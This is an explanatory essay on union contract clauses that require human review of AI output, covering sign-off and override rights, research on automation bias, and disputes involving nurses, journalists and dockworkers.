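# Union contracts that require human review of AI, and whether they improve oversight

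## What a human-review clause is and how to judge one

A human-review clause is a term in a union contract that requires or entitles a person to check, run, overrule or reconsider what an AI system does. Unions in hospitals, newsrooms, universities, film production and ports have negotiated such terms. One of the plainest is in an American news publisher's contract with a local of the NewsGuild, a union of news workers. The employer must treat anything an AI system writes as raw material, which "requires editing and fact-checking by a human prior to being published". Kresge, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Resource Guide for Addressing AI in Higher Education*, reprint the sentence as a sample for college faculty drafting their own contract demands.

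The clause requires an editor to review the machine's work before readers see it. On its own, it doesn't specify how long the editor has for each article, whether the editor may refuse to publish, or who is responsible for mistakes that get through. Under the same wording, an editor with twenty minutes and the power to kill the story might stop most errors, while one with ninety seconds and a quota would mostly serve as someone to blame, a position that the researcher Madeleine Elish calls a "moral crumple zone". Judging whether such clauses improve oversight, create reviewers in name only, or do both in different workplaces requires some knowledge of how union contracts work and how people check machines.

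### How a collective agreement works

A collective agreement is a contract between a union and an employer that sets pay and working rules for a group of workers. In the United States, a union that wins majority support in a group of jobs (the bargaining unit) negotiates for everyone in it, including people who never join. Once the two sides agree on a tentative text, union members vote on it. If they approve it, it binds both sides for a fixed term, often about three years.

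About 4,200 nurses at the NewYork-Presbyterian hospitals reached a tentative agreement on February 19, 2026, after nearly six weeks on strike. According to *Victory*, an announcement by the New York State Nurses Association (NYSNA), the agreement put safeguards against AI in their contracts for the first time. The nurses approved it on February 21, according to the Australian nurses' magazine The Lamp. It also covered pay, health benefits, staffing levels and workplace violence. A clause on AI is usually one item in a package like this, and a union may have to give up something else to get it.

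The National Labor Relations Act, the federal law that governs most private employers, requires them to bargain over wages, hours and working conditions, but not over other subjects (other statutes cover public employees). According to the Roosevelt Institute's *Significant Decisions*, the act does not clearly require employers to bargain over algorithmic management (software that schedules, rates or disciplines workers). Unions therefore have no guaranteed right to bargain over it.

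Most contracts also contain a management-rights clause, which reserves to the employer any decisions the rest of the contract does not restrict, usually including the choice of equipment and methods. An employer with broad management rights can often buy an AI system before talking to the union. The Communications Workers of America (CWA) factsheet *Identifying and Addressing Workplace AI* (2026) distinguishes "decisional bargaining", over whether and how the employer will use a tool, from "effects bargaining", over how the tool will change working conditions. This difference probably matters a good deal for oversight, because requiring a person to approve each output affects how the employer uses the tool. A union that can bargain only over effects can ask for training or job security, but has a weaker claim to insist on that approval. CWA also warns its locals that older contract language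 on technology likely did not anticipate AI, and that arbitrators may have to decide how it applies.

A union enforces its contract through grievance and arbitration. It first files a grievance, a formal charge that the employer has broken a term of the contract. Managers and union representatives then try to settle the grievance in a set series of meetings. If they fail, the union can take the case to an outside arbitrator, whom the two sides normally choose together and whose ruling binds both. CWA's *It’s in Your Contract* bases its whole argument for bargaining over AI on this "power to grieve, arbitrate, and enforce".

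The grievance process can be slow. Journalists at Politico filed grievances over two AI products in August 2024, and the arbitrator ruled for them in November 2025. NewsGuild's *VICTORY* reports that the company agreed to shut both products down after months of further negotiation. A reader misled by a false summary, or a patient harmed by a bad recommendation, has no standing to file a grievance, so even a clause that protects the public works only if the union decides to spend time and money enforcing it.

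The same procedure also protects individual workers. Most American employees outside unions work at will, so an employer may dismiss them for any reason the law does not forbid, or for none. Union contracts commonly replace this with just cause, which means the employer may discipline or dismiss a worker only for a proven and sufficient reason, and the union can make the employer prove it to an arbitrator. A person who reviews AI output might need that rule if she delays work by rejecting the output or approves something that turns out to be wrong. In either case, a manager who wants to punish her has to show what she did and why it deserved punishment.

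In Germany and some other European countries, employees also elect a works council, which is legally separate from the union. The law requires employers to inform and consult the council and, on certain matters, to get its consent. An American union would have to win these rights in bargaining.

### What the clauses require

A *staffing rule* requires a person to operate or attend a machine. The City University of New York's 2023–27 contract has a similar rule, which the American Federation of Teachers quotes in its AI toolkit (AFT 2026). It requires the instructor of record for every course, "regardless of modality", to hold an instructional staff title. The quoted sentence does not mention AI. It means a person must hold the post, but it does not specify how much of the teaching that person does.

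A *sign-off rule* requires a person to check AI output before anyone uses or publishes it. The news publisher's clause is one example. Kresge and colleagues reproduce another, from a Writers Guild of America East contract, which requires an editorial employee to first review any story, article or image that generative AI made. That employee may come from outside the bargaining unit, so the contract doesn't guarantee that the reviewer has union protection.

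An *override right* lets a worker set aside an AI recommendation on professional judgment. Under a California Nurses Association contract excerpted by Kresge and colleagues, technology "shall not limit the Nurse's exercise of clinical judgment". The New York nurses' agreement, as paraphrased by the World Socialist Web Site (2026), lets a nurse who disagrees with an AI recommendation use her own clinical judgment. The site, a harsh critic of the union, complains that the clause does nothing to stop AI from eliminating nurses' jobs. At the University of Michigan, library, archive and museum staff represented by the union LEO-GLAM have a right that applies earlier, since they use their professional judgment to decide when AI is appropriate in their work at all. Unlike a sign-off rule, an override right doesn't have to be used, so a nurse can follow every recommendation without checking it and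 still comply with the contract.

An *appeal right* lets workers ask for a person to reconsider an AI-based decision about them. Alexander Hertel-Fernandez, a political scientist at Columbia University, asked union members about one version, a right to dispute decisions based on electronic monitoring data, for Equitable Growth's *How union contracts are protecting U.S. workers from automated management and surveillance* (2026). A warehouse worker with this right could contest a warning triggered by her scanner data. This reverses the positions, since the worker is the person the machine's error would hurt and the reviewer is likely to be a manager.

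Contracts often also include a *notice-and-bargain clause*, which requires the employer to tell the union about new technology and negotiate over it before use. This gives the union a chance to ask for a reviewer, and for the time and training the reviewer will need, before the system is running, but the clause does not itself appoint one. An American Federation of Government Employees contract has a strong version for electronic performance-management systems: "Nothing will be implemented until negotiations are completed." Politico's contract requires 60 days' notice and good-faith bargaining, according to NewsGuild's *POLITICO journalists win landmark arbitration on AI protections* (2025), but only for tools that would materially affect job duties or could lead to layoffs, and the two sides could disagree about which tools qualify. The Brown University postdoctoral researchers' contract,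 which AFT also quotes, requires the university only to notify the union of AI policies that affect working conditions and discuss them.

### Four questions about the review

Every party can comply with a human-review clause without the reviewer catching a single error. A clause should therefore be judged by its *oversight quality*, which is how much human review reduces the number of harmful errors that get through, after counting the errors the reviewer adds. Assessing it means answering four questions.

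One test of a clause is whether the review takes place, since an employer can sign a clause and then skip the review. According to NewsGuild's account of the ruling, the arbitrator in the Politico case found that Politico had put AI summaries of the 2024 Democratic convention on its homepage without human editing, although the contract required human oversight.

The reviewer also has to spot the error. People tend to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, which psychologists call automation bias, and they can easily miss one wrong name in a fluent summary. Errors missed at this stage add to any missed at the previous one. An editor who reads half the summaries and notices half the errors in them stops about a quarter of the total.

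One test of a human-review clause is whether the reviewer can act on her own judgment. A nurse may see that an AI recommendation is wrong but be unable to depart from it because the software or her supervisor won't let her. National Nurses United, the largest American nurses' union, published a survey of 2,300 members in 2024. Healthcare Brew's *Nurses are setting rules about AI in their contracts* reports that 29 percent of respondents said they could not override the AI with their own clinical judgment, and 48 percent said automated reports often did not match their assessments. The union was surveying its own members about a technology it was campaigning to restrict, so the figures are better evidence that the problem exists than of how common it is.

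Human review improves results only when the errors it removes outweigh the errors it adds. A nurse who overrules a correct warning makes a *false override*, which leaves the patient worse off than if nobody had reviewed the warning. Even if nurses read every alert, have full authority to overrule it and use that authority freely, their review could still do harm on balance if they reject good advice about as readily as bad.

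A *nominal reviewer* is someone whose job is designed without the time, the information or the authority to change the result, so the answer to at least one of the first three questions is no. A careful editor who must approve four hundred summaries in a shift is a nominal reviewer, because the quota leaves too little time to check them, but an editor who just misses a subtle error late in the evening is not. The fourth question covers bad judgment separately, because a reviewer with ample time and full authority can still be wrong, and that calls for a different remedy, such as better training or no review at all.

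Regulation can give employers a reason to appoint a reviewer in name only. California's new regulations on automated decisions, which businesses must follow from January 2027, apply only to technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, so an employer who can claim enough human involvement avoids them. The Roosevelt Institute objects that employers assess that involvement themselves and no outside body verifies it, so a formal reviewer may be enough even if that person cannot intervene. An employer could meet a loosely worded sign-off rule in a union contract the same way.

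The clauses address these questions unevenly. A sign-off rule covers whether review happens, and an override right covers whether the reviewer can act. A staffing rule ensures that someone is available to review but doesn't require them to do it, and an appeal right applies only after a decision and only if the worker asks. Very little of the wording addresses whether the reviewer can notice an error, which depends on workload, training and the quality of the system. A few contracts address this indirectly. The Chicago Teachers Union's contract requires the school board to test software before rolling it out, and a Machinists' union contract commits the company to develop procedures for overseeing and evaluating AI systems (both quoted by Kresge and colleagues). Neither gives reviewers more time, but a system that has passed a serious test should make fewer errors for them to catch.

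### How common the clauses are

Nobody has counted how many American workers have a human-review clause. The best collection of wording is the UC Berkeley Labor Center's inventory, for which Kresge (2025), in *Negotiating Tech*, reviewed over 500 contracts and drew provisions from more than 175 agreements. Those figures can't be used to calculate the share of union contracts that regulate AI, because the provisions cover every sort of workplace technology, from distance teaching to the sensors that professional athletes wear, and some are long-standing. Kresge also built the inventory to show the range of what unions have negotiated rather than to estimate a rate.

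Hertel-Fernandez surveyed 1,634 union members in January and February 2025. Thirty-eight percent reported at least one contract provision on automated management or surveillance, and another 42 percent did not know what their contract contained. Advance notice was the most common provision, at 23 percent, while between 12 and 18 percent reported a right to dispute decisions. These figures reflect members' beliefs about their contracts, and there is some reason to doubt them. Members whose contracts dated from 2021 or earlier reported such provisions more often (51 percent) than those with contracts from 2024 or 2025 (36 percent), the opposite of what we would expect if unions have been adding them recently. The survey also did not cover sign-off rules or override rights. Equitable Growth itself notes that no comprehensive data on coverage exist.

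A growing number of journalism contracts include some language on AI. CWA, the NewsGuild's parent union, at one point counted 58, and by July 2026 the NewsGuild's president, Jon Schleuss, put the figure between 85 and 90 in Axios' *Inside the AI protections union workers are winning*. But language on AI covers much more than human review. The Economic Policy Institute's *Strengthening collective bargaining to protect workers from AI* gives limits on surveillance and protections against job displacement as examples of safeguards that unions have already secured, and neither requires anyone to check a machine's work.

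Even if every union contract had a human-review clause, about eight in nine American wage and salary workers would still be without one. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Union Members — 2025* (2026) reports that unions represented 16.5 million of these workers in 2025, or 11.2 percent, including 1.8 million who had a union contract but weren't members. Union membership was much higher in the public sector, at 32.9 percent, than in the private sector, at 5.9 percent. It was 1.3 percent in professional and technical services and 0.8 percent in finance.

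## Four views of what these clauses do

People who write about human-review clauses, or about the systems they cover, fall roughly into four camps. Union officials and labor scholars think a contract makes a nominal review real. Researchers who study how people supervise software doubt that the reviewer can do the job at all. Employers and some economists see the clauses as a way to keep people on the payroll. Critics on the left of the labor movement think a union that settles for review has given up its say over whether to use the system, which is the decision that mattered. The camps rarely answer one another directly. The port employers were arguing about cranes, and the best-known skeptic was writing about judges and police officers, so the implications for a nurse or an editor with a union contract aren't obvious.

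### A contract makes the review real

Unions base their case on what the reviewer knows. Margaret Poydock and Samantha Sanders of the Economic Policy Institute write that workers are best placed to identify how AI affects their jobs. *Worker Power and the Voice in the AI Response Report* (2024), from Harvard Law School's Center for Labor and a Just Economy, makes a similar claim and concludes that workers and their organizations should take part in decisions about deploying AI.

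*Risky Business* (Hwang, 2024), an article in National Nurses United's magazine, gives an example of the knowledge they have in mind. Jeff Breslin, a nurse for 29 years at a hospital in Lansing, Michigan, was working from an automated hand-off, a summary that software compiles from a patient's chart for the next shift. It left out a medication. Breslin knew why the patient was there and which drugs were usual for that treatment, so he searched the notes and found the order charted in the wrong place. He said he could otherwise have given a harmful dose. Someone with only the summary would probably have missed the omission.

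A reviewer who sees that a recommendation is wrong also has to be willing to say so. Following the machine's recommendation is usually easier to defend afterwards than departing from it, so a worker whom the employer can fire at will has a strong reason to follow it. National Nurses United therefore demands, in its 2024 principles on AI, a right to override these systems "without the threat of discipline or discharge". A just-cause rule, which an arbitrator can enforce, gives some of that protection even in a contract that never mentions AI.

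The arbitrator also matters when the employer skips the review altogether. A law that requires human review usually relies on a regulator or court to discover that the review has lapsed. People who work beside the system often know within days, and their union can file a grievance, as the journalists at Politico did.

Keck Medicine of USC, in Los Angeles, announced a system called Clairvia, which rates how much care each patient needs and so affects how many nurses a unit gets. According to Hwang, the nurses demanded to bargain and asked for a written commitment that the bedside nurse would stay responsible for the rating. They were preparing to picket when management said in a memo that only a registered nurse could make the final decision about the hours of care needed. Allysha Shin, one of the nurses, said it was now up to them to enforce it. She also said that since the switch to Clairvia,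 the hours of resource nurses, who help out across a unit, had been shrinking because the software's figures did not justify them. The nurses had won the authority they asked for, but the software's figures evidently still had considerable influence on staffing.

Mishal Khan, who tracks state legislation on workplace technology, presents the labor scholars' view. In *Co-opting or Centering the Human Worker in the Digital Age?* (2026), Khan distinguishes bills that only require some human involvement from those that put the "worker in command", with a right to reject, modify or override the system's output. Unions and professional associations have often backed the stronger kind. One California bill on critical infrastructure would give workers "unimpeded authority" to override an AI model, and an earlier version would also have barred performance metrics that might pressure them into accepting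 the model's recommendations. Khan thinks the strongest protections may come from detailed rules for each industry, and suggests union contracts as templates because the people who negotiate them know how the work is done.

A little survey evidence supports this side. In the appendix to its survey of union members, Equitable Growth reports that members with a contract provision on automated management tend to say they understand these tools better and have more meaningful input into workplace technology. The unions would expect this, but members who take an interest in the technology may also be more likely to know what their contract contains.

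### People cannot do the checking

The fullest statement of the skeptical case concerns governments rather than employers, and it was published before chatbots had reached most workplaces. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, then at the University of Michigan, collected 41 laws, bills, guidance documents, manuals and court rulings that prescribe a role for people when public agencies use algorithms. He argues that people cannot do the checking these policies assign them, and that the promise that they will do it makes bad systems acceptable.

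Green sorts the documents into three approaches. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine, following Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation. He objects that even token human involvement exempts a decision from such a rule, which gives an agency a reason to appoint someone who simply approves whatever the machine decides. Many of these laws also let people ask for human review after a machine has decided about them. By then the decision has already affected them, and they must know about the right and have the means to use it. An appeal right in a union contract has the same weakness, although a union representative can at least tell the worker about the right and help her use it.

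Fourteen documents stress human discretion, much as an override right does. Green presents evidence that people use their discretion badly, both when they accept an algorithm's output and when they override it. London police officers checking matches from a live facial recognition system judged them correct at three times the true rate. American judges have often departed from an algorithm's advice, but mainly to detain defendants it had recommended for release. They have also often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score.

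The other seven documents call for "meaningful" human involvement, but none defines the term. Green finds three conditions in them. The reviewer must be free to disagree with the system, understand how it works, and weigh all the relevant information instead of relying on the output. He says that reviewers in most high-stakes settings are already free to disagree, and that results have not improved. Efforts to help them understand the system can backfire. In some experiments, explanations led people to trust recommendations more even when these were wrong, and in another, people who could see a model's workings became worse at noticing its mistakes. Automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output, has persisted in studies where participants were trained and explicitly told to verify it.

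In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the problem behind all of this as one of the "ironies of automation". An agency usually adopts an algorithm because it predicts better than the staff do, then asks the same staff to check its predictions. Green argues that judging whether a prediction is sound is harder than making one.

The second flaw Green identifies follows from the first. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges at sentencing to consult COMPAS, a score that estimates how likely a defendant is to be arrested again. The court had doubts about the score's accuracy and about due process, but it approved the score's use because judges would keep their discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green replies that if the score is not allowed to change any sentence, it is useless, and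 if it is allowed to, the court's doubts still stand.

The promise also shifts blame. After a false facial recognition match led Detroit police to arrest an innocent Black man, the three companies behind the system blamed the officers. The police chief also blamed them, citing sloppy investigative work, and the department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96 percent of the time. Green agrees that the officers could have investigated better, but holds the chief and the vendors more responsible because they chose the system. Elish calls this pattern a moral crumple zone.

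Private employers offer similar assurances. When KQED, a San Francisco broadcaster, asked Kaiser Permanente about its use of AI, the hospital company replied that its physicians and care teams are "always at the center of decision-making". Kaiser also says that it tests its tools rigorously. Its claim about decision-making may well be accurate, but a skeptic would point out that it would reassure patients just as much if the staff couldn't catch the AI's errors.

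Green wants to move the burden from the reviewer to the institution, in two stages, rather than let algorithms run unsupervised. An agency would first have to justify the algorithm in writing. He would rule out some uses altogether, such as police facial recognition. For the rest, the agency would assess how far the decision depends on individual judgment and how well the algorithm has performed in rigorous, transparent tests. People should decide alone when the decision needs a lot of judgment and the algorithm is untrustworthy. If the decision needs little judgment and the algorithm is trustworthy, the algorithm should do most of the work, and too much human involvement could make the results worse. In mixed cases people would decide by default, and the agency could bring in the algorithm only if trials showed that it improved their decisions.

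The trials set the proposal apart from most AI policy. The agency would study people using the algorithm, first members of the public in a laboratory and then practitioners. It would keep tracking overrides after launch. Under the proposal, everyone should assume that human oversight does not work until the agency has this evidence. In the second stage, the agency would publish its justification and wait for approval from the public or an elected body. Green's model is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments need the council's permission to use surveillance technology.

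Very little in American union contracts resembles this. The Chicago teachers' software-testing clause comes closer than any sign-off rule, and a notice-and-bargain clause at least requires the employer to explain itself in advance. Green and the unions hold similar views on blame, though. He writes in a footnote that operators should not be immune, but that their accountability should depend on whether anyone could reasonably have expected them to do the job. An arbitrator hearing a just-cause case could ask much the same question.

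### Replies to Green, and later work

Green's paper includes some evidence against its own argument. He cites an evaluation of a child-welfare algorithm in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which found that staff overrode many of its errors. He also says that making people record a preliminary decision before they see an algorithm's seems to help.

*Better Together?* (2025) offers a more direct answer from a field experiment in child welfare, where staff decide whether to investigate families. When staff could consult an algorithm, disparities in who was investigated were smaller than when staff decided alone. Disparities by race, ethnicity, gender and socioeconomic status were also smaller than the researchers estimate they would have been if the algorithm had decided alone. That second comparison relies on a calculation rather than observed decisions, and smaller disparities do not necessarily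 mean fewer missed errors. Still, this is a case from ordinary government work in which people reduced the harm an algorithm would probably have done.

Another reply accepts much of Green's evidence but blames the design of the job. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) notes that monitoring and intervention take expert judgment, so the overseer is typically someone who knows the field or has training in detecting AI failures. It calls the design of that person's work an overlooked part of the problem. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes requiring approval of every decision as the strongest but slowest form of control, one that degrades into rubber-stamping as volume rises. It also treats oversight more as an organizational problem than an interface problem. Unions could have a role under both arguments, since they regularly bargain over workload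 and training.

Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) take Green's argument further in *Humanwashing*, where they compare the phrase "human in the loop" to a polluter's green advertising. They advise readers who see the phrase to ask what effect the human has and whether anyone has shown it. They also cite Vaccaro and colleagues' survey of more than a hundred studies, which found that people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone.

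That average is easy to misread, because a nurse working with software may do worse than a good nurse working alone and still do better than the software alone. Once a hospital has decided to use the software, the second comparison is the one that matters. But the survey also found that where the AI was already better than the person, the combination performed worse than the AI alone. If that holds in workplaces, a review clause could lose its value, or even do harm, as the systems improve. The survey found losses in decision tasks and gains in creative ones, so the result may matter more for hospitals than for newsrooms.

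None of Green's 41 documents is a union contract, and he did not set out to test whether job protection changes how people review. His evidence about judges still poses a problem for the unions' argument. It suggests that judges tend to override the algorithm in the wrong cases, even though they have more authority and independence than a contract is ever likely to give a nurse.

### The clauses protect jobs and slow useful technology

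Employers made their case most publicly in the ports. USMX (2024), which bargains for employers on the East and Gulf Coasts, announced on November 13, 2024, that two days of talks with the dockworkers' union had stalled over technology. It said the union was insisting on terms that would "move our industry backward" by restricting equipment that some ports had used for nearly two decades. The employers said they wanted to modernize to improve safety, efficiency and capacity, and denied that they wanted to eliminate jobs.

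The union, the International Longshoremen's Association, gave a different account the same day. ILA (2024) told members it had always supported modernization that increased volumes and efficiency. It said management had given an assurance at the start of the week that neither full nor semi-automation was under discussion, and had then proposed semi-automation.

Neither side named the equipment, but according to a source in Angell's *Zero automation tolerance* (2024), the dispute was about rail-mounted gantry cranes, which stack containers closely in the yard. Dockworkers run these cranes remotely from an office, and one worker can run several. The dispute was therefore over how many cranes each worker could run, which a staffing rule sets, and not over removing people from the operation. In their statements, neither side addressed whether a worker running one crane would prevent accidents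 that a worker running four would miss.

USMX's *How Port Modernization Is Critical to Supporting the Future*, a longer statement from December 3, 2024, makes the economic case for modern cranes. Most ports have no spare land, so they can handle more cargo only by packing containers more densely, which requires these cranes. One terminal was limited to 775,000 containers with traditional equipment. After it brought in the new cranes, its volume nearly doubled and its workforce rose from about 600 a day to nearly 1,200. USMX argues that "unworkable restrictions" on such equipment would therefore hold back union jobs as well as trade.

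The employers chose this example, and it covers only one terminal. If volume and employment both roughly doubled, each worker handled about as many containers as before, and the gain came from fitting more cargo onto the same land rather than from saving labor. Whether other terminals could do the same would depend on whether there was enough extra cargo for them all.

Economists and policy analysts make a broader argument, that everyone else bears the cost of a required worker. The American Enterprise Institute's *The longshoremen are making the wrong demands* describes the union's proposed ban on automation as a tax on most Americans for the benefit of a small and powerful group, and adds that faster ports might employ more dockworkers. The economics writer Noah Smith (2024) argues in *Make-work is not the future of work* that working people need automation and better skills. *Modernizing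 Labor Law*, a Mercatus Center paper by Palagashvili and Sharfuddin (2025), adds that union members can lose too, because the gains a union wins by acting as a monopoly may hurt their long-term prospects.

*Unions and Their Drag on Productivity and Competitiveness* (2025), from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank, extends the argument beyond the ports. ITIF accepts that union pressure can be good for society when it pushes firms toward higher skills and productivity. It objects to resistance to automation, and its examples include the actors' limits on AI and the freight rail unions' opposition to automated inspections and one-person crews. It says technology can safely do the railroad work. That claim concerns oversight as well as cost, because if a machine inspects as well as a person, a rule that keeps the person there adds expense without improving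 safety.

Most of these writers have bans and staffing rules in mind. They say little about much lighter requirements, such as a sign-off rule that takes an editor five minutes an article. Employers also seem to want less at the bargaining table than the public argument suggests. In Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s AI Plan Leaves Labor Groups Wanting More Tech Guardrails*, attorneys say companies are asking for flexibility, including language that confirms management's right to use new technology. Companies would still have to notify the union and discuss the effects with it.

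Employers and skeptics can agree that a reviewer adds nothing and still draw opposite conclusions. ITIF sees a useless reviewer as a reason to run the machine without one, while Green would first ask whether the agency should be using the machine.

### A right to review concedes the deployment

Critics to the left of the unions' official position say the argument over reviewers starts too late, because by the time a contract lets a nurse disagree with a recommendation, the hospital has already bought the system that makes it. Jacobin's *The Problem With AI Is About Power, Not Technology* (2024) attributes the damage to jobs to the relationship between employers and workers, not to the technology itself. In Brave New Europe's *Workers must challenge the narrative of tech progress*, the historian Jason Resnikoff says unions need not accept employers' definition of progress. If these critics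 are right, a clause that lets the employer choose the system doesn't address the main problem.

Labor Notes' *Four Union Strategies to Fight on A.I* offers unions advice based on this view. Its author, the organizer Keith Brower Brown, calls AI "a management power grab, disguised as an inevitable technical upgrade". As a first step, he writes, a union that accepts some tools should settle which union jobs will run them and double-check their work. He advises unions with enough strength to also block some uses outright and to use staffing limits to resist heavier workloads justified in the name of efficiency.

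He is wary of unions accepting new technology in exchange for other benefits. In 1960 the West Coast dockworkers accepted containers and mechanization in return for better pay, pensions and a guaranteed number of jobs. Only the top tier of members got the guarantee, and by Brower Brown's account they then felt little urgency about organizing the inland warehouses where the work was going. He thinks such a deal at best makes the technology more expensive to impose and gives the union some time.

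National Nurses United belongs in this camp as well as the first. In the same principles where it demands an override right, the union also demands bargaining over "whether and how" a hospital should use a technology, before the hospital selects one, and says developers and employers should have to prove safety. Michelle Mahon, a nursing practice official at the union, went further in Fierce Healthcare's *National Nurses United pushes back against deployment of 'unproven' AI in healthcare*, calling for hospitals to stop using untested tools immediately. Bargaining over whether to use a system is still weaker than a veto, because under American labor law an employer that has bargained in good faith to a deadlock can generally impose its last offer. A union that wants the power to refuse has to get it written into the contract.

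The Roosevelt Institute's *Democratically Deploying AI Means Letting Labor Lead* argues that even when unions get a chance to influence technology, that chance often comes too late to be meaningful.

The nurses also demand more staff. According to Mills Rodrigo (2026), in *The Nurses Union Breaking Ranks to Fight AI in Hospitals*, many unions ask for a say in how employers introduce AI, but National Nurses United would prefer that hospitals employ more nurses, though it doesn't reject the technology altogether. The union is campaigning for a federal law on the number of patients per nurse. Aretha Morgan, a New York nurse whom Hwang quotes, compares the hospitals' spending on AI to a race to the moon "when we just need more nurses".

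Review takes time, so staffing affects oversight as well as jobs. According to a report by Erin Maher, Denash Forbes, a nurse and a director of the New York State Nurses Association, complained that nurses at Mount Sinai have to check the work of Sofiya, an AI assistant in the cardiac catheterization lab. E.C. Mitchell, an intensive-care nurse at Kaiser, told Hwang that he could spend close to an hour following up false alerts when he might have been checking on sicker patients. An override right doesn't give nurses more time for this work, but a guaranteed number of nurses might, so the critics' remedy could also make the first camp's clauses work better.

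The harshest view comes from Schreiber (2026), in *NYSNA pushes through sellout to end nurses' strike at NewYork-Presbyterian Hospital*, on the World Socialist Web Site. If AI directly reduces the number of employees, the new contract commits the hospital and the union only to "meet and discuss" ways of avoiding the reduction. At Mount Sinai, where nurses had demanded 700 new hires, management agreed to 30. But Schreiber also reports that an arbitrator had already awarded nurses about $400,000 that year for understaffing at NewYork-Presbyterian, and that the hospital had appealed and paid nothing. This counts against staffing guarantees, his own side's remedy, because they need enforcing just as much as a right to review does.

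### How the first two views can both be true

The unions and the skeptics seem to contradict each other, often because they are making different comparisons. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a hospital's warning system would cause 100 harmful errors a year without human review. Nurses who can be fired for slowing things down catch 10 of them, while nurses with an override right and a just-cause rule catch 30. The union can fairly say that its contract tripled the number of errors caught, and a skeptic can fairly say that 70 still reach patients and that a nurse is now on record as responsible for each one.

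The skeptic can also argue that the clause helped cause the 70 errors, as well as prevent the 30, if the hospital would not have bought the system without being able to promise that a nurse checks every warning. In that case, whether patients are better off than before depends on how many mistakes the nurses made without the system, a number that neither side usually provides.

Khan comes closest to holding both views. She calls human-review requirements "a hard-won victory" against total automation, but warns that employers can use a cursory review as an escape clause.

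### The facts in dispute

The camps disagree partly about values, such as how much slower a port should run to protect dockworkers' jobs, and no study will settle that. They also disagree about four matters of fact, on which evidence could change their minds.

The most basic issue is detection, meaning how often a reviewer notices the AI's errors and how often she rejects correct outputs. Green thinks reviewers do badly at this almost everywhere. The unions are counting on reviewers with experience like Breslin's, while ITIF is counting on AI that no longer needs human review.

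Union protection may not change how a reviewer acts, even if she can spot errors. The first view holds only if workers who can't be fired without just cause, and who can take disputes to an arbitrator, override the AI more often than other workers do, and in the right cases. If they accept its output at the same rate as other workers, the contract protects their jobs without improving oversight.

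The skeptics expect a named reviewer to take the blame for failures that managers and vendors caused, while the unions expect the grievance procedure to protect her. Some lawmakers seem to think health workers need more protection than that. Khan describes a 2026 California bill that would shield them from liability when an AI system causes harm.

The fourth view is about enforcement, which every camp except the employers' depends on. A sign-off rule, a veto and a staffing guarantee are all promises by an employer, and a hospital that goes to court to avoid paying for understaffing might well do the same when a required review isn't done.

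## What hospital contracts say

National Nurses United published its AI principles in 2024 as a bill of rights. The fifth, the right to override AI "without the threat of discipline or discharge", is a useful standard for assessing hospital contracts. It covers clinical decision support, the software that suggests tests and treatments, and systems that rate how sick patients are and help set staffing. Under this principle, a nurse at Keck could override a Clairvia rating or a false alarm about a patient's blood pressure.

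The right has limits. A nurse has to stay within her scope of practice, meaning the tasks her license allows, so a registered nurse could question a drug the software recommended but couldn't prescribe another one. The override also has to be "clinically appropriate", and a hospital could argue afterwards that it was not. Even the union's preferred wording would not protect every nurse who overrules the software, but she and her manager would argue about whether she was right about the patient instead of whether she followed the system.

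The document also covers what a nurse needs to use the right well. Clinicians would be able to see the data and clinical research behind a recommendation, and a language model would have to give reasons they can understand. The union also says that technology is no substitute for appropriate staffing, which is as close as it comes to demanding time for review, but it doesn't ask for a limit on how many alerts a nurse must handle in a shift. Hospitals have agreed to parts of the document, most often the part about judgment.

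### Disagreeing with the system at the bedside

Montefiore, a hospital system in the Bronx, agreed to one of the clearest rights to override AI. According to Gothamist, which saw a copy of the tentative agreement, employees may use their clinical judgment to override patient care decisions supplied by AI or machine learning. Montefiore's nurses were among nearly 15,000 who walked out at several New York hospitals on January 12, 2026. Their union, NYSNA, announced the vote to accept the agreement in *Nurses at Montefiore, Mount Sinai Hospital and Mount Sinai Morningside and West* (2026), dated February 11.

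NewYork-Presbyterian's clause is similar, but in Schreiber's paraphrase it covers AI "recommendations" rather than "decisions". The difference could matter where software does more than advise. Suppose a system moves a patient to a lower level of monitoring unless someone objects. A Montefiore nurse could cite a right to override that decision, but a NewYork-Presbyterian nurse would first have to persuade an arbitrator that it counts as a recommendation. Both versions come from reporters' summaries, so the contracts' actual wording may be more similar.

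Montefiore's clause is narrower than the union's standard in that it applies only to patient care decisions. A hospital could argue that the clause doesn't cover a score used to set the number of nurses on a unit, because that is a staffing decision. The clause also doesn't change the software. Some nurses said in National Nurses United's survey that they could not override the AI. If that is because the program won't accept a different entry, they would have grounds for a grievance under the clause but still couldn't correct the chart right away.

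Neither summary mentions discipline. If the contract has the usual just-cause rule, a nurse disciplined by Montefiore for an override should have a good case, because the hospital would struggle to justify punishing something the contract allows. Her case would be weaker if her manager gave a different reason, such as falling behind with her other patients while she checked.

Several other New York hospitals have accepted language on AI. According to NYSNA (2026), the contract that nurses at NewYork-Presbyterian Brooklyn Methodist ratified on August 28 contains "provisions to protect RN clinical judgement". *Nurses Overwhelmingly Ratify New Contract at Catholic Health/ St. Charles* (NYSNA, 2026) summarizes the contract at St. Charles, a Long Island hospital, with almost the same phrase. The phrase could describe a right that a nurse can use during a shift, or only a general statement that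 the hospital respects her judgment, and an arbitrator would treat the two very differently.

The St. Charles summary is much more specific about staffing than about AI. The hospital will hire 15 full-time nurses for a float pool, a group trained to cover several units. Staffing disputes will have short deadlines, and the contract explicitly lets the arbitrator issue awards for violations. The union lists a new protection against discipline for nurses who use sick time, but no such protection, deadline or remedy for the AI terms. The two sides evidently knew how to attach consequences to a promise, and they did so for staffing, which had brought the nurses close to a strike.

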